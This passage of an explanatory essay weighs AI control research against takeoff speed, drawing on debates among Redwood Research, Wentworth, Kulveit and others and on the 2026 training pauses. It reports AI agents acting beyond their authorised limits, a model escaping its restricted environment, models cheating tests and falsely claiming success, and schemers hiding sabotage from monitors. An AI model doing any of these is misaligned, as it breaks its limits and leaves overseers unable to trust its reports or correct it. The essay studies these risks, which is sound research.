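Even then, the coalition would have to decide when a member may move to the next level of capability. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. An international regulator might employ people from a rival country, and the leading company would have to show them its most valuable secrets. Carlsmith thinks this could prevent cooperation even between governments that want it. He still prefers a system that checks each new step over a single long pause after which the race resumes as before. Checking each step suits control, because a developer has to test its safeguards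 again for every new model anyway.

Carlsmith also takes the drawbacks of slowing down seriously. A worldwide body strong enough to stop AI development could be abused, and a slowdown that bound only democracies could give authoritarian states the lead. Delay would also postpone any help from safe superintelligence in preventing deaths and other disasters. Using rough figures for those dangers, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds a reduction that large easy to believe for the first few years of delay, but not necessarily for decades.

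### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training, mostly after AI agents had acted outside their authorised limits.

| Company | When it began | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
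| Anthropic | August | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), Heath reported on OpenAI's August pause, which came after an unreleased model got out of its restricted environment. OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

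OpenAI's September pause came closest to what proponents of control have in mind. A model had gained access it shouldn't have had, and the company stopped and improved its safeguards before continuing. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test the new defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

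So a company that catches its AI misbehaving may stop, as the case for control assumes. But OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, and the same kind of problem had already led to a pause in August. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, even the September pause hurt its competitive position.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Employees of the leading companies also called for pacing in an open letter.

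In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in late November that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment before it went on, though this time there had been no incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay was still in effect in early December.

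The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could check any of this, since only the company knew the original date and it would decide when its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed, in a legal filing before it sold shares to the public, a delay of more than a month, so the blogger accepts that something really was delayed. But the company released new models in September and again in November, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, mentions new models from OpenAI and Google that had come out by late November.

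Six weeks is about a tenth of the 15 months in the earlier example. AI was also perhaps doubling the speed of research at the time, so the delay left time for little of the research that proponents of control hope to do with a longer one. It was better suited to preparing safeguards in advance.

Anthropic also began to test a speed limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable, but may use it for safety and security. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

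This directly answers Bushnaq's objection, because it lets safety researchers use a new AI before capability researchers do. A 90-day wait would also be just long enough for the three months of setup in the earlier example, while 14 days would cover less than a sixth of it. But a company could keep using its older models for capability research during the wait. If those models were already good enough to design a successor, the limit would slow the company down much less.

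Amodei said that only a law could make all companies comply. On the same day, OpenAI called for a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety techniques improved. But President Trump had refused in late September to slow AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The route Carlsmith considered most promising, regulation within one country, therefore lacked the support of the US government, whose support mattered most.

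The available lead was also shorter than Redwood Research had guessed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if those companies slowed down together with all the setup already done, the year of research in the earlier example would use up a 12-month lead. A company that slowed down alone would have only a few months, as in Greenblatt's Plan C.

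Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks the risk can't become very small without many years of slowdown, even if AIs help with the research. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

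How much a slowdown by the US alone could achieve depends on how much research remains. If that research would take a hundred years at human pace instead of 30, the 43 months calculated earlier would be more than three times the longest lead Amodei describes.

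## Would control fall short even in a slow takeoff?

A long period of controllable AI reduces risk only if the safety research done during it is correct. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects much of that research to be wrong, even if AI improves slowly. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that control addresses only a small part of the danger.

### Wentworth's argument

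Wentworth starts with a deliberately simple two-stage model. Early transformative AI, with roughly human ability, comes first. Superintelligence comes later, and he expects it to kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity unless some hard technical problems are solved before it is built. Nobody knows how to solve them. The hope behind control, as he describes it, is that early AI will solve them.

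He thinks most of the danger lies in the second stage. Many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 to 20 per cent because, he says, they think that is how likely an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for the risk of successful scheming. But an early AI that never schemes can still leave the problems of superintelligence unsolved, and he expects most catastrophes to happen that way.

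So far, the argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. A superintelligence that arrives after ten years of slow progress is as dangerous as one that arrives after ten weeks, if people are equally unprepared for it. But a slow takeoff would give them more time to prepare, so the argument depends on Wentworth's reasons for thinking they might waste it.

In the path to disaster he considers most typical, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces slop, meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team doesn't notice because it has only worked on much weaker AI. The company adopts the supposed solution and lets its AI improve itself, and by the time anyone finds the mistake, it is too late.

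Wentworth illustrates this with AI-generated pictures of "baby peacocks", small birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but the pictures aren't obviously wrong to someone who has never seen a chick. Somebody eventually has to look at a real chick to catch the mistake, but people have to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence before there is a real superintelligence to examine.

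He describes several variants. The AI might flatter the team by finding clever arguments for its favourite ideas. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get reassuring arguments with fatal loopholes, because convincing a few particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. Or the team might test the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, which wouldn't show that its research was any good.

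In other variants, the company never consults its alignment team, or wants the team only for appearances. One commenter objected that no technical research can fix bad leadership, so these cases aren't a weakness specific to control. Wentworth answered that companies and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly in a field that somebody understands well, such as electrical engineering.

Control does little about slop because a sloppy AI isn't trying to evade its developer's controls. If Wentworth is right about the main danger, a developer could control its AIs perfectly for ten years and still end up with a solution that doesn't work.

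### Would more time expose the mistakes?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, work out a similar worry in more detail in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They assume for the sake of argument that no AI is sabotaging the research, and they set aside the case where nobody finds a solution, since people would at least know that they had failed. They focus on the remaining case, in which the research contains serious errors that nobody notices, and people become confident that the next AI is safe when it isn't.

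They expect such errors because alignment research involves many tasks with no clear standard of success that people tend to misjudge. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do great harm, so they have to run substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much they can infer from the results. They also have to combine many results that may share the same flaw.

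Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on one theory of how AIs behave. Suppose a team initially thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. If the shared theory means that all ten provide no more evidence than one, the chance is still 33 per cent. A team that wrongly treated the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident, even if every paper were sound by its own standards.

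People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think an AI's will be harder to catch. Training rewards an AI for work its reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Current models already show some of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They do this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly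 easily today, but that's partly because the tasks are still easy to check.

AIs do much better when a test can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception and flattery. For every fault, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

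Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because an objective test, rather than a fallible reviewer, decides whether a fix works. Wentworth had predicted that the same AIs would make real breakthroughs where people could check the results but produce slop in alignment. The experiment supports his view that checking matters. But if he meant all alignment research, it also shows that he was wrong, because some of that research is easy enough to check that AIs can already do it well.

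A slow takeoff would help somewhat with the rest. Reviewers would be less rushed, and there would be more time for one result to contradict another. Science often corrects itself this way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

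But physicists needed both time and the ability to run the experiment to correct the mistake. Psychologists have found it harder to correct their errors because their hypotheses are harder to test. The decisive test of a theory of how to align a superintelligence may be to build one, and people might not survive if the theory is wrong. Slow growth gives people more chances to notice bad alignment research, but it doesn't make the research easier to verify.

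People could use the extra time to get better at checking. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems with known answers, such as research projects completed after a model's training data ends. Developers could also give non-experts AI help with tasks that normally only experts can judge, and see whether they reach the right answer. This work can start before takeoff begins. Developers would still have to guess whether a method that worked on those problems would work on the ones that matter.

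Some commenters hoped that better AIs would solve the problem themselves. One argued that an AI at least as good at alignment research as he was would know when it was writing slop. Wentworth replied that knowing this isn't enough. A language model may be able to write like an expert yet produce mediocre work because its training doesn't reward better work. More capable AI therefore helps only if developers find a way to reward correct research that people can't easily recognise as correct.

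### A chain of AIs

Wentworth thinks the problem stays much the same with more than two stages, as in a slow takeoff, where many generations of AI would come between the first useful one and superintelligence. The last generation before superintelligence has to work out how to align it. The generation before that has to make sure its successor really does this work, and so on back to the people who build the first one.

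Bowkis and colleagues describe more hopefully the same plan, in which each AI helps people show that the next one is safe. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, the current one may still be able to do the research needed to align the next. The plan depends on continuous progress, and the speed of that progress matters only because each step must leave enough time for the research.

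Smaller steps have to be safer, though, because there are more of them. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of getting its successor right, ten generations in a row have about a 60 per cent chance of success. A smoother takeoff with 20 steps would need about a 97.5 per cent chance at each step to match that. That seems achievable if halving the gap between generations makes the research much easier. This calculation assumes that each generation fails independently. If they all inherit the same mistaken assumption, extra steps add less risk, but they are also less likely to reveal the mistake.

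Another reason Wentworth doubts that experience would accumulate along the chain is that he thinks most current alignment methods, including control, are unlikely to survive even fairly small changes in how AI works. AI might, for example, improve mainly by reasoning at such length that the record of its thoughts resembles that of a whole society. People could then read only a tiny fraction of it, and a few samples would mean little out of context. The AI's words might also reveal little about what it would do, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty and have quite different effects.

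If he is right, what matters is how often AI changes in kind. A slow takeoff could include several such changes over ten years, each making earlier lessons obsolete, while a fast one might include none.

### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of the main limitations of control. He didn't think it justified giving control less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research effort. He thought preventing early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research was good in a very wide range of circumstances. He also thought control would probably reduce the risk from models that were "moderately superintelligent", though he admitted this was vague.

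Shlegeris added that slop would probably be much harder to fix if the AIs producing it were also scheming. When a reviewer finds an honest mistake, the AI that made it can help look for similar ones, but a scheming AI has reason to hide them. He counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, although he said that most work on control until then had been about preventing sudden catastrophes.

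Wentworth doubted that early AIs would scheme enough, or well enough, for scheming to be the main obstacle. He argued that if slop and scheming both stayed at about their 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to aligning a superintelligence. Shlegeris thought that for this to be true, huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would have to be plotting against people without it mattering, which seemed crazy to him.

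Wentworth answered that he didn't expect that situation to arise. The AIs that matter most might arrive before there were so many. Reading the AIs' written reasoning might still be enough to catch a plot. They might not scheme by default, or might fail to cooperate with one another. Or the future might be too strange for the comparison with a society of von Neumanns to be useful.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite, and neither position includes a claim about takeoff speed.

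The post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* finds Wentworth's account plausible and concludes that capabilities and alignment researchers share an interest in reducing slop. That shared interest makes the work easier to fund, but it also means Bushnaq's objection applies too, since an AI that does more reliable research can also help build its successor faster.

### A commenter's numbers

Another commenter made up some numbers for the two-stage model to see whether it really counts against control. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent in the first stage and 99 per cent in the second. Humanity survives only if it gets through both, so

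chance of survival = (1 − first-stage risk) × (1 − second-stage risk)

A billion dollars spent on control reduces the first risk from 10 to 5 per cent, while the same money spent on alignment reduces the second from 99 to 98 per cent.

| Extra spending | Survive first stage | Survive second stage | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |

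Alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control does. The commenter still concluded that both were worth billions of dollars, because even 0.05 percentage points is a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

The difference comes from combining very unequal risks with the assumption that a billion dollars roughly doubles the *odds* of surviving either stage. The odds rise from 9:1 to 19:1 in the first stage and from 1:99 to about 2:98 in the second. If the chance of survival is p, doubling the odds multiplies it by 2/(1 + p), which is almost 2 when p is tiny and almost 1 when p is large, so money always does more good in the more dangerous stage. Even if spending on control made the first stage completely safe, the overall chance of survival would be only 1 per cent, because that is the chance of surviving the second stage.

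The calculation therefore assumes what Wentworth set out to show, that the second stage is far more dangerous. If the second stage's risk were only 20 per cent, the starting chance of survival would be 72 per cent, which control would raise to 76 per cent and alignment to 80 per cent. Alignment would still raise it more, but only by twice as much as control. If a slow takeoff makes the second stage much safer, control becomes more valuable relative to alignment.

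The model also treats the two stages as separate, so it leaves out Shlegeris's point about scheming and slop. With the original numbers, control would be worth about as much as alignment if it also raised the chance of surviving the second stage from 1 to 1.9 per cent, nearly doubling the chance that the safety research succeeds. It could do that if sabotage were a major reason for the research to fail, but not if honest mistakes caused most failures. The comparison therefore depends on why the research would fail, which Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree about but never debated.

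### Would control remove useful warnings?

*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), by the researcher Jan Kulveit, raises a worry that applies even if control works as its proponents intend. He argues that control makes little difference if alignment goes well, but that if alignment goes badly, control may prevent the medium-sized disasters that would have frightened people into acting. That would leave only complete takeovers and warnings that nobody heeds.

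Kulveit's argument relies on society being hard to overthrow. The Chinese government, for example, would resist an AI that tried to seize power from it. In most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, he thinks the rest of the world would have stopped it anyway, and everyone would have seen why it was dangerous. If an AI company stops it in private, outsiders may get only a vague statement that the safety systems worked as designed.

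He compares control to a dam that can hold back the floods that come every ten years, but not those that come every 50. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also points to aviation, where governments enforced safety rules only after people died, even when the problems were already known.

One reader replied that it seemed naively evil to let a disaster happen that one could prevent. Kulveit said he wasn't asking anyone to create warnings deliberately. But the reader had objected to letting disasters happen, and Kulveit's argument does imply that preventing some of them could be a mistake.

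Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that it made control harmful overall. People usually get more evidence of a danger when they look for it, as control requires. Kulveit is right only if control would prevent incidents that would provoke a strong response and carry very little risk of ending in takeover. The best example Greenblatt could think of was a fairly weak AI that escapes, has less than a 1 per cent chance of disempowering people, and does obvious damage while trying. He thought this unlikely.

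Greenblatt expects a capable schemer to bide its time and hide any sabotage. Nobody outside would notice, so without control there might be no warning. Kulveit disagrees because he thinks gaining power invisibly is much harder than gaining it visibly, and that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes. He therefore expects a smooth range of incidents, from small to catastrophic, and prefers that less clever systems cause them.

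Greenblatt asked whether the same reasoning would favour releasing powerful AIs for anyone to run, since this would cause a lot of visible trouble. He could see a coherent case for it, but expected it to kill a great many people and make slowing down almost impossible.

They also disagreed about what happens after a company catches its AI. Kulveit doubted that any leading company would take strong action, such as shutting down. The pauses of 2026 give each of them some support. OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for a major disaster, but soon resumed it.

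The objection is weaker if takeoff is fast, because a warning helps only people who have time to act on it. Suppose control reduces the first-stage risk from 10 to 5 per cent, as in the commenter's model, and the second-stage risk is 50 per cent. Suppose also that without control, a fifth of the cases in which people survive the first stage include a frightening but limited disaster. If there is time to respond, the disaster leads to reforms that halve the second-stage risk. Assume that control prevents all these disasters and that nobody learns from the attempts it stops.

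| | Survival without control | Survival with control |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act on the warning | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| No time to act | 45% | 47.5% |

On these invented numbers, control does harm in the slow takeoff but helps in the fast one. Its harms and benefits balance in the slow takeoff if about 11 per cent of the cases include such a disaster. Greenblatt thinks such disasters are rare, which would make control worthwhile at either speed. The case for control would also be stronger if people learned from the attempts it caught.

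Whether a takeoff is too fast depends on how long society takes to respond. Suppose that when the disaster happens, AI is two years of progress at the usual pace from being too powerful for society to stop, and governments need a year to pass and enforce a law. If progress continues at that pace, they finish with a year to spare. If it doubles, they finish just in time. At five times the usual pace, they have less than five months.

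Greenblatt suggested that he and Kulveit might disagree partly because he assumes a faster takeoff than Kulveit does, or thinks more about the cases where it is fast. If takeoff is slow, a company could preserve much of the warning by publishing what its safeguards catch, in enough detail for outsiders to see how bad it could have been. Kulveit doubts that companies would do this, because a frank account might threaten their survival.

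## Is control worth preparing if takeoff will probably be fast?

Researchers choosing projects and companies setting budgets have to decide how much to put into control before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. Even if they expect a fast takeoff in which control works badly, they need to know how much risk preparing it now would remove, and whether the same time and money would do more good elsewhere.

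### The case for being ready

In the 2024 post, Redwood Research considered only methods that a developer could justify without new science. Many other ideas for dealing with schemers depend on what goes on inside a model, or on how its training carries over to new situations. These ideas may work very well, but nobody yet knows how to show that they would work on a model trying to defeat them.

Having less time strengthens the case for control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought developers might have to manage scheming soon. They knew of no research that was overwhelmingly likely to make control obsolete, and thought it plausible that ten years of work on alternatives would produce nothing usable. They expected work on control to be much more tractable than work on alignment for reducing the risk from schemers over the following eight years. Their argument is about how soon dangerous AI arrives,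 but a fast takeoff has a similar effect because it leaves little time to do new science once that AI exists.

Shlegeris also thinks control suits companies in a hurry. He told 80,000 Hours that Redwood Research specialises in harm reduction, which means finding the measures that reduce risk most when the budget is tiny or the situation is already bad. He complained that many people plan to measure how likely an AI is to be misaligned but have no plan for what to do if the answer is "maybe". He would be surprised if anyone could get the chance of scheming below 5 per cent before an intelligence explosion, and he expects companies to use their AIs anyway, perhaps because a more careless competitor is doing so.

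He once thought that misalignment in AIs able to replace AI researchers would be a really hard problem. By 2025 he thought that about 40 measures, none very hard, would probably deal with much of it. But he had also become far more pessimistic about how many of the 40 a company would find time for.

Shlegeris thinks ten well-chosen employees could substantially reduce the risk even at a company with little interest in the problem, for example by investigating what its AI agents do and looking for attempts to escape. Such a team would also give outsiders something specific to ask for. The company would be more likely to sign a safety standard proposed by an industry body if someone on staff already knew how to meet it.

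Shlegeris imagined these ten people using about 3 per cent of the company's computing power on measures that don't get in anyone's way. One critic thought 0.3 per cent more realistic, and said that almost no useful measure would leave other people's work undisturbed, though checking the AIs' actions afterwards might come close. If the critic is right, a rushed company will accept even less than Shlegeris hopes, and somebody has to develop measures that use little computing power and are easy to adopt before the rush begins. Shlegeris thinks it makes sense to do a good part of this work now rather than wait for better AI to make it easier, because some of it has long lead times.

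### What a fast takeoff takes away

The argument against preparing control is that it does less good when AI improves quickly. A developer that can use its safeguards for four months will prevent less harm, and get less safety research done, than one that can use them for two years. If AI jumps past the range of capabilities where the safeguards are useful, the developer can't use them at all.

This is a good reason to expect less from control in a fast takeoff, but it doesn't follow that there is less reason to prepare. If control takes three months to set up, preparing in advance adds three months of use whether AI stays controllable for two years or for four months. Those extra months probably matter more in the four-month case, where the developer would otherwise have had only one month of use.

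Shlegeris thinks rapid progress could even help in one way. If automated researchers made four years of ordinary progress in one year, he roughly estimates the gain would be ten-thousandfold. A company could give up a factor of 100 to get an AI whose reasoning people can read, and still be a hundred times better off than before. But he adds that a company in a brutal race couldn't make this trade, and he thinks such a race is pretty likely.

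### Which takeoff should researchers plan for?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered this choice for safety research in general. They think a slow takeoff is more likely to end well. Researchers don't yet know what form powerful AI will take, so some of their work may be useless. In a slow takeoff they would see the problem more clearly, which could make their work several times more valuable. The public would see it too, and might support perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

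They nevertheless advise researchers to aim their work at a fast takeoff, because so little safety work will get done in that case that extra work is likely to make much more difference.

Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose each doubling of total safety work adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and people do 1,000 person-years of work in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one. An extra 100 person-years would then add about 0.7 points in the fast takeoff and 0.007 in the slow one. If the extra work were useful in only one of the two, the slow takeoff would have to be nearly 100 times as likely as the fast one before researchers should aim at it.

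This assumes that a little work can achieve something. If success required at least 10,000 person-years, neither 1,000 nor 1,100 would be enough, and the extra work in the fast takeoff would be wasted. In a discussion of the piece by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a reader asked whether the advice depends on how hard the problem is. The reply was that difficulty should change the conclusion only modestly, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard it is.

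The likelihood of a fast takeoff is a weaker objection to preparing control than to working on alignment. If Redwood Research is right that developers can get useful control without a breakthrough, even a little work should help. But this doesn't justify preparing control for a jump in capabilities. Hardly anyone would be ready for a jump, so any work that helped would be extremely valuable, but control would no longer help after it.

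Shlegeris made a related point in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* in 2022, before he proposed control. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the research themselves. In a slow takeoff, companies encounter milder versions of the same problems and assign their own staff to them, so people who worry early should try to predict what the companies will leave undone.

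The pauses of 2026 resemble his slow case in this respect, because OpenAI responded to incidents far less serious than a takeover. Companies that have already had such incidents will probably build a fair amount of monitoring and security without encouragement. They have less reason to prepare for a scheming AI that causes no incidents until it can win, so early work on control may be most useful against that kind of AI.

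### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that preparing control now would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points in a slow takeoff, by 4 in a fast but continuous one, and by nothing after a jump. Someone who gives these a 40, 45 and 15 per cent chance should expect a gain of

0.40 × 8 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.15 × 0 = 5.0 points

Someone else expects faster progress and gives them chances of 20, 50 and 30 per cent. This lowers the expected gain to 3.6 points. The second person thinks a slow takeoff is only half as likely as the first does, but still expects almost three quarters as much benefit from preparing control.

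The two figures may also be reversed, with early preparation reducing the risk by 4 points in a slow takeoff and 8 in a fast one. Companies in a slow takeoff would have time to do much of this preparation themselves, while in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever was ready.

| | Slow | Fast but continuous | Jump | Expected gain if preparation helps more in a slow takeoff | Expected gain if it helps more in a fast one |
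|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 45% | 15% | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Second person | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.6 points | 4.8 points |

Most of the difference between the two people's expected gains comes from the probability they give to a jump. The second person gives a slow takeoff 20 percentage points less than the first does, and gives 5 points more to a fast continuous takeoff and 15 more to a jump. With the original figures, moving the 5 points lowers the expected gain by 0.2 and moving the 15 lowers it by 1.2. With the 8 and the 4 swapped, moving the 5 points raises it by 0.2 and moving the 15 lowers it by 0.6.

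So someone who becomes much more confident that takeoff will be fast can still have good reason to prepare control, provided they expect it to be continuous. Even someone certain of a fast continuous takeoff would expect a gain of 4 points, or 8 if the figures are swapped. The first person gives a jump a 15 per cent chance, which lies between Greenblatt's two estimates for a sudden gain worth two years of progress. A reader convinced by Byrnes would put the chance of a jump well above the second person's 30 per cent.

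For the second person, it matters nearly as much whether preparation helps more in a slow takeoff or a fast one. Suppose another project would reduce the risk by 4.5 points at any takeoff speed. The first person should prefer control with either set of figures, but the second should prefer it only if preparation helps more in a fast takeoff. Nobody knows the real figures, and people argue far more about the probabilities than about how much early preparation would help in each case.

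### Dividing the effort

Most funders and companies can support several projects at once. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu recommends moving people from alignment to control until one more researcher would reduce the risk equally in either field. He guessed that this would split his readers about evenly between the two, and that an alignment researcher reading the post had about a 45 per cent chance of doing more good in control. Wentworth, who argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger comes from problems that control doesn't address, would presumably move far fewer people.

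People face a similar choice between preparing for powerful AI to arrive soon and preparing for it to arrive later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, separates the likelihood of each arrival date from leverage, meaning how much good a strategy would do if AI arrived then. The usual argument for planning around an early date is that early arrival would be more dangerous and fewer people would have had time to prepare. This is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument about fast takeoffs. But if AI arrives later, there is more time to train researchers and learn what the AI will be like, so a project begun now could also achieve more.

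Ord is very uncertain about when AI will be capable of taking over the world. According to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord's median is 2038, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord wants governments to guard against such AI arriving early while also building treaties and institutions that may take many years. Control preparation that needs few resources fits this approach, since it would be useful soon and would take little away from the slower projects.

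### Trying to make takeoff slower

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is a mistake to choose an overall strategy as if a fast takeoff were certain, because the strategy may affect how fast takeoff is. They say people should generally push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence the speed.

Slowing takeoff could do more good than preparing control. Suppose that without control, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent in a slow takeoff and 40 per cent in a fast continuous one. Moving 5 points of probability from fast to slow then reduces the overall risk by 1 point. A policy would have to move 25 points to match the 5.0-point reduction that the first person in the example expects from control. That is a large shift, but a slowdown that bound every leading developer might achieve it.

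It can be hard to tell which choices would slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled on the brain, which would probably be harder to understand and control. They thought it might also be worse at improving itself for the same reason, so people who want a slow takeoff should perhaps prefer it. Byrnes, however, expects brain-like AI to bring the fastest takeoff of all.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that takeoff could be slower if it started earlier. He distinguished between how soon human-level AI arrives and how quickly much more powerful AI follows, and thought it safest for human-level AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly.

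Altman's argument relies on the idea of a compute overhang, a stock of chips much larger than the first human-level AI needs. If that AI arrives soon, it may need nearly all the chips available, and its developer would then have to wait for more before scaling it up. If it arrives after many more years of chip production, the developer could scale it up immediately. Altman also thought that companies could coordinate more easily if AI came early. In 2023, two writers made the strongest case they could for his view, though they didn't fully accept it. They pointed out that there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western.

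They added that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study the AI that matters. One reader guessed that pausing would gain six months at the current level of AI but lose three months during takeoff. On that estimate, not pausing is better if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. It easily would be for research that AI can speed up 30-fold. But for the human work of setting up control, a month is worth about the same at either time, so a developer whose safeguards aren't ready might prefer to pause and gain the six months.

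*Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees with Altman about the safest combination, but its author would still slow AI progress if possible. Critics object that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. If better software is enough for an intelligence explosion, a shortage of chips may not prevent one. Less than a year after publishing his argument, Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips, which would tend to create the overhang he had warned about. By 2026, by Amodei's figures, Chinese models were rarely more than a year behind the leading American ones, so coordination among a few Western companies would no longer be enough.

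For control, building human-level AI early is a poor gamble unless the safeguards are already in place. A company that builds it a year sooner loses a year of preparation, and takeoff may still be fast, which would leave very little time to catch up.
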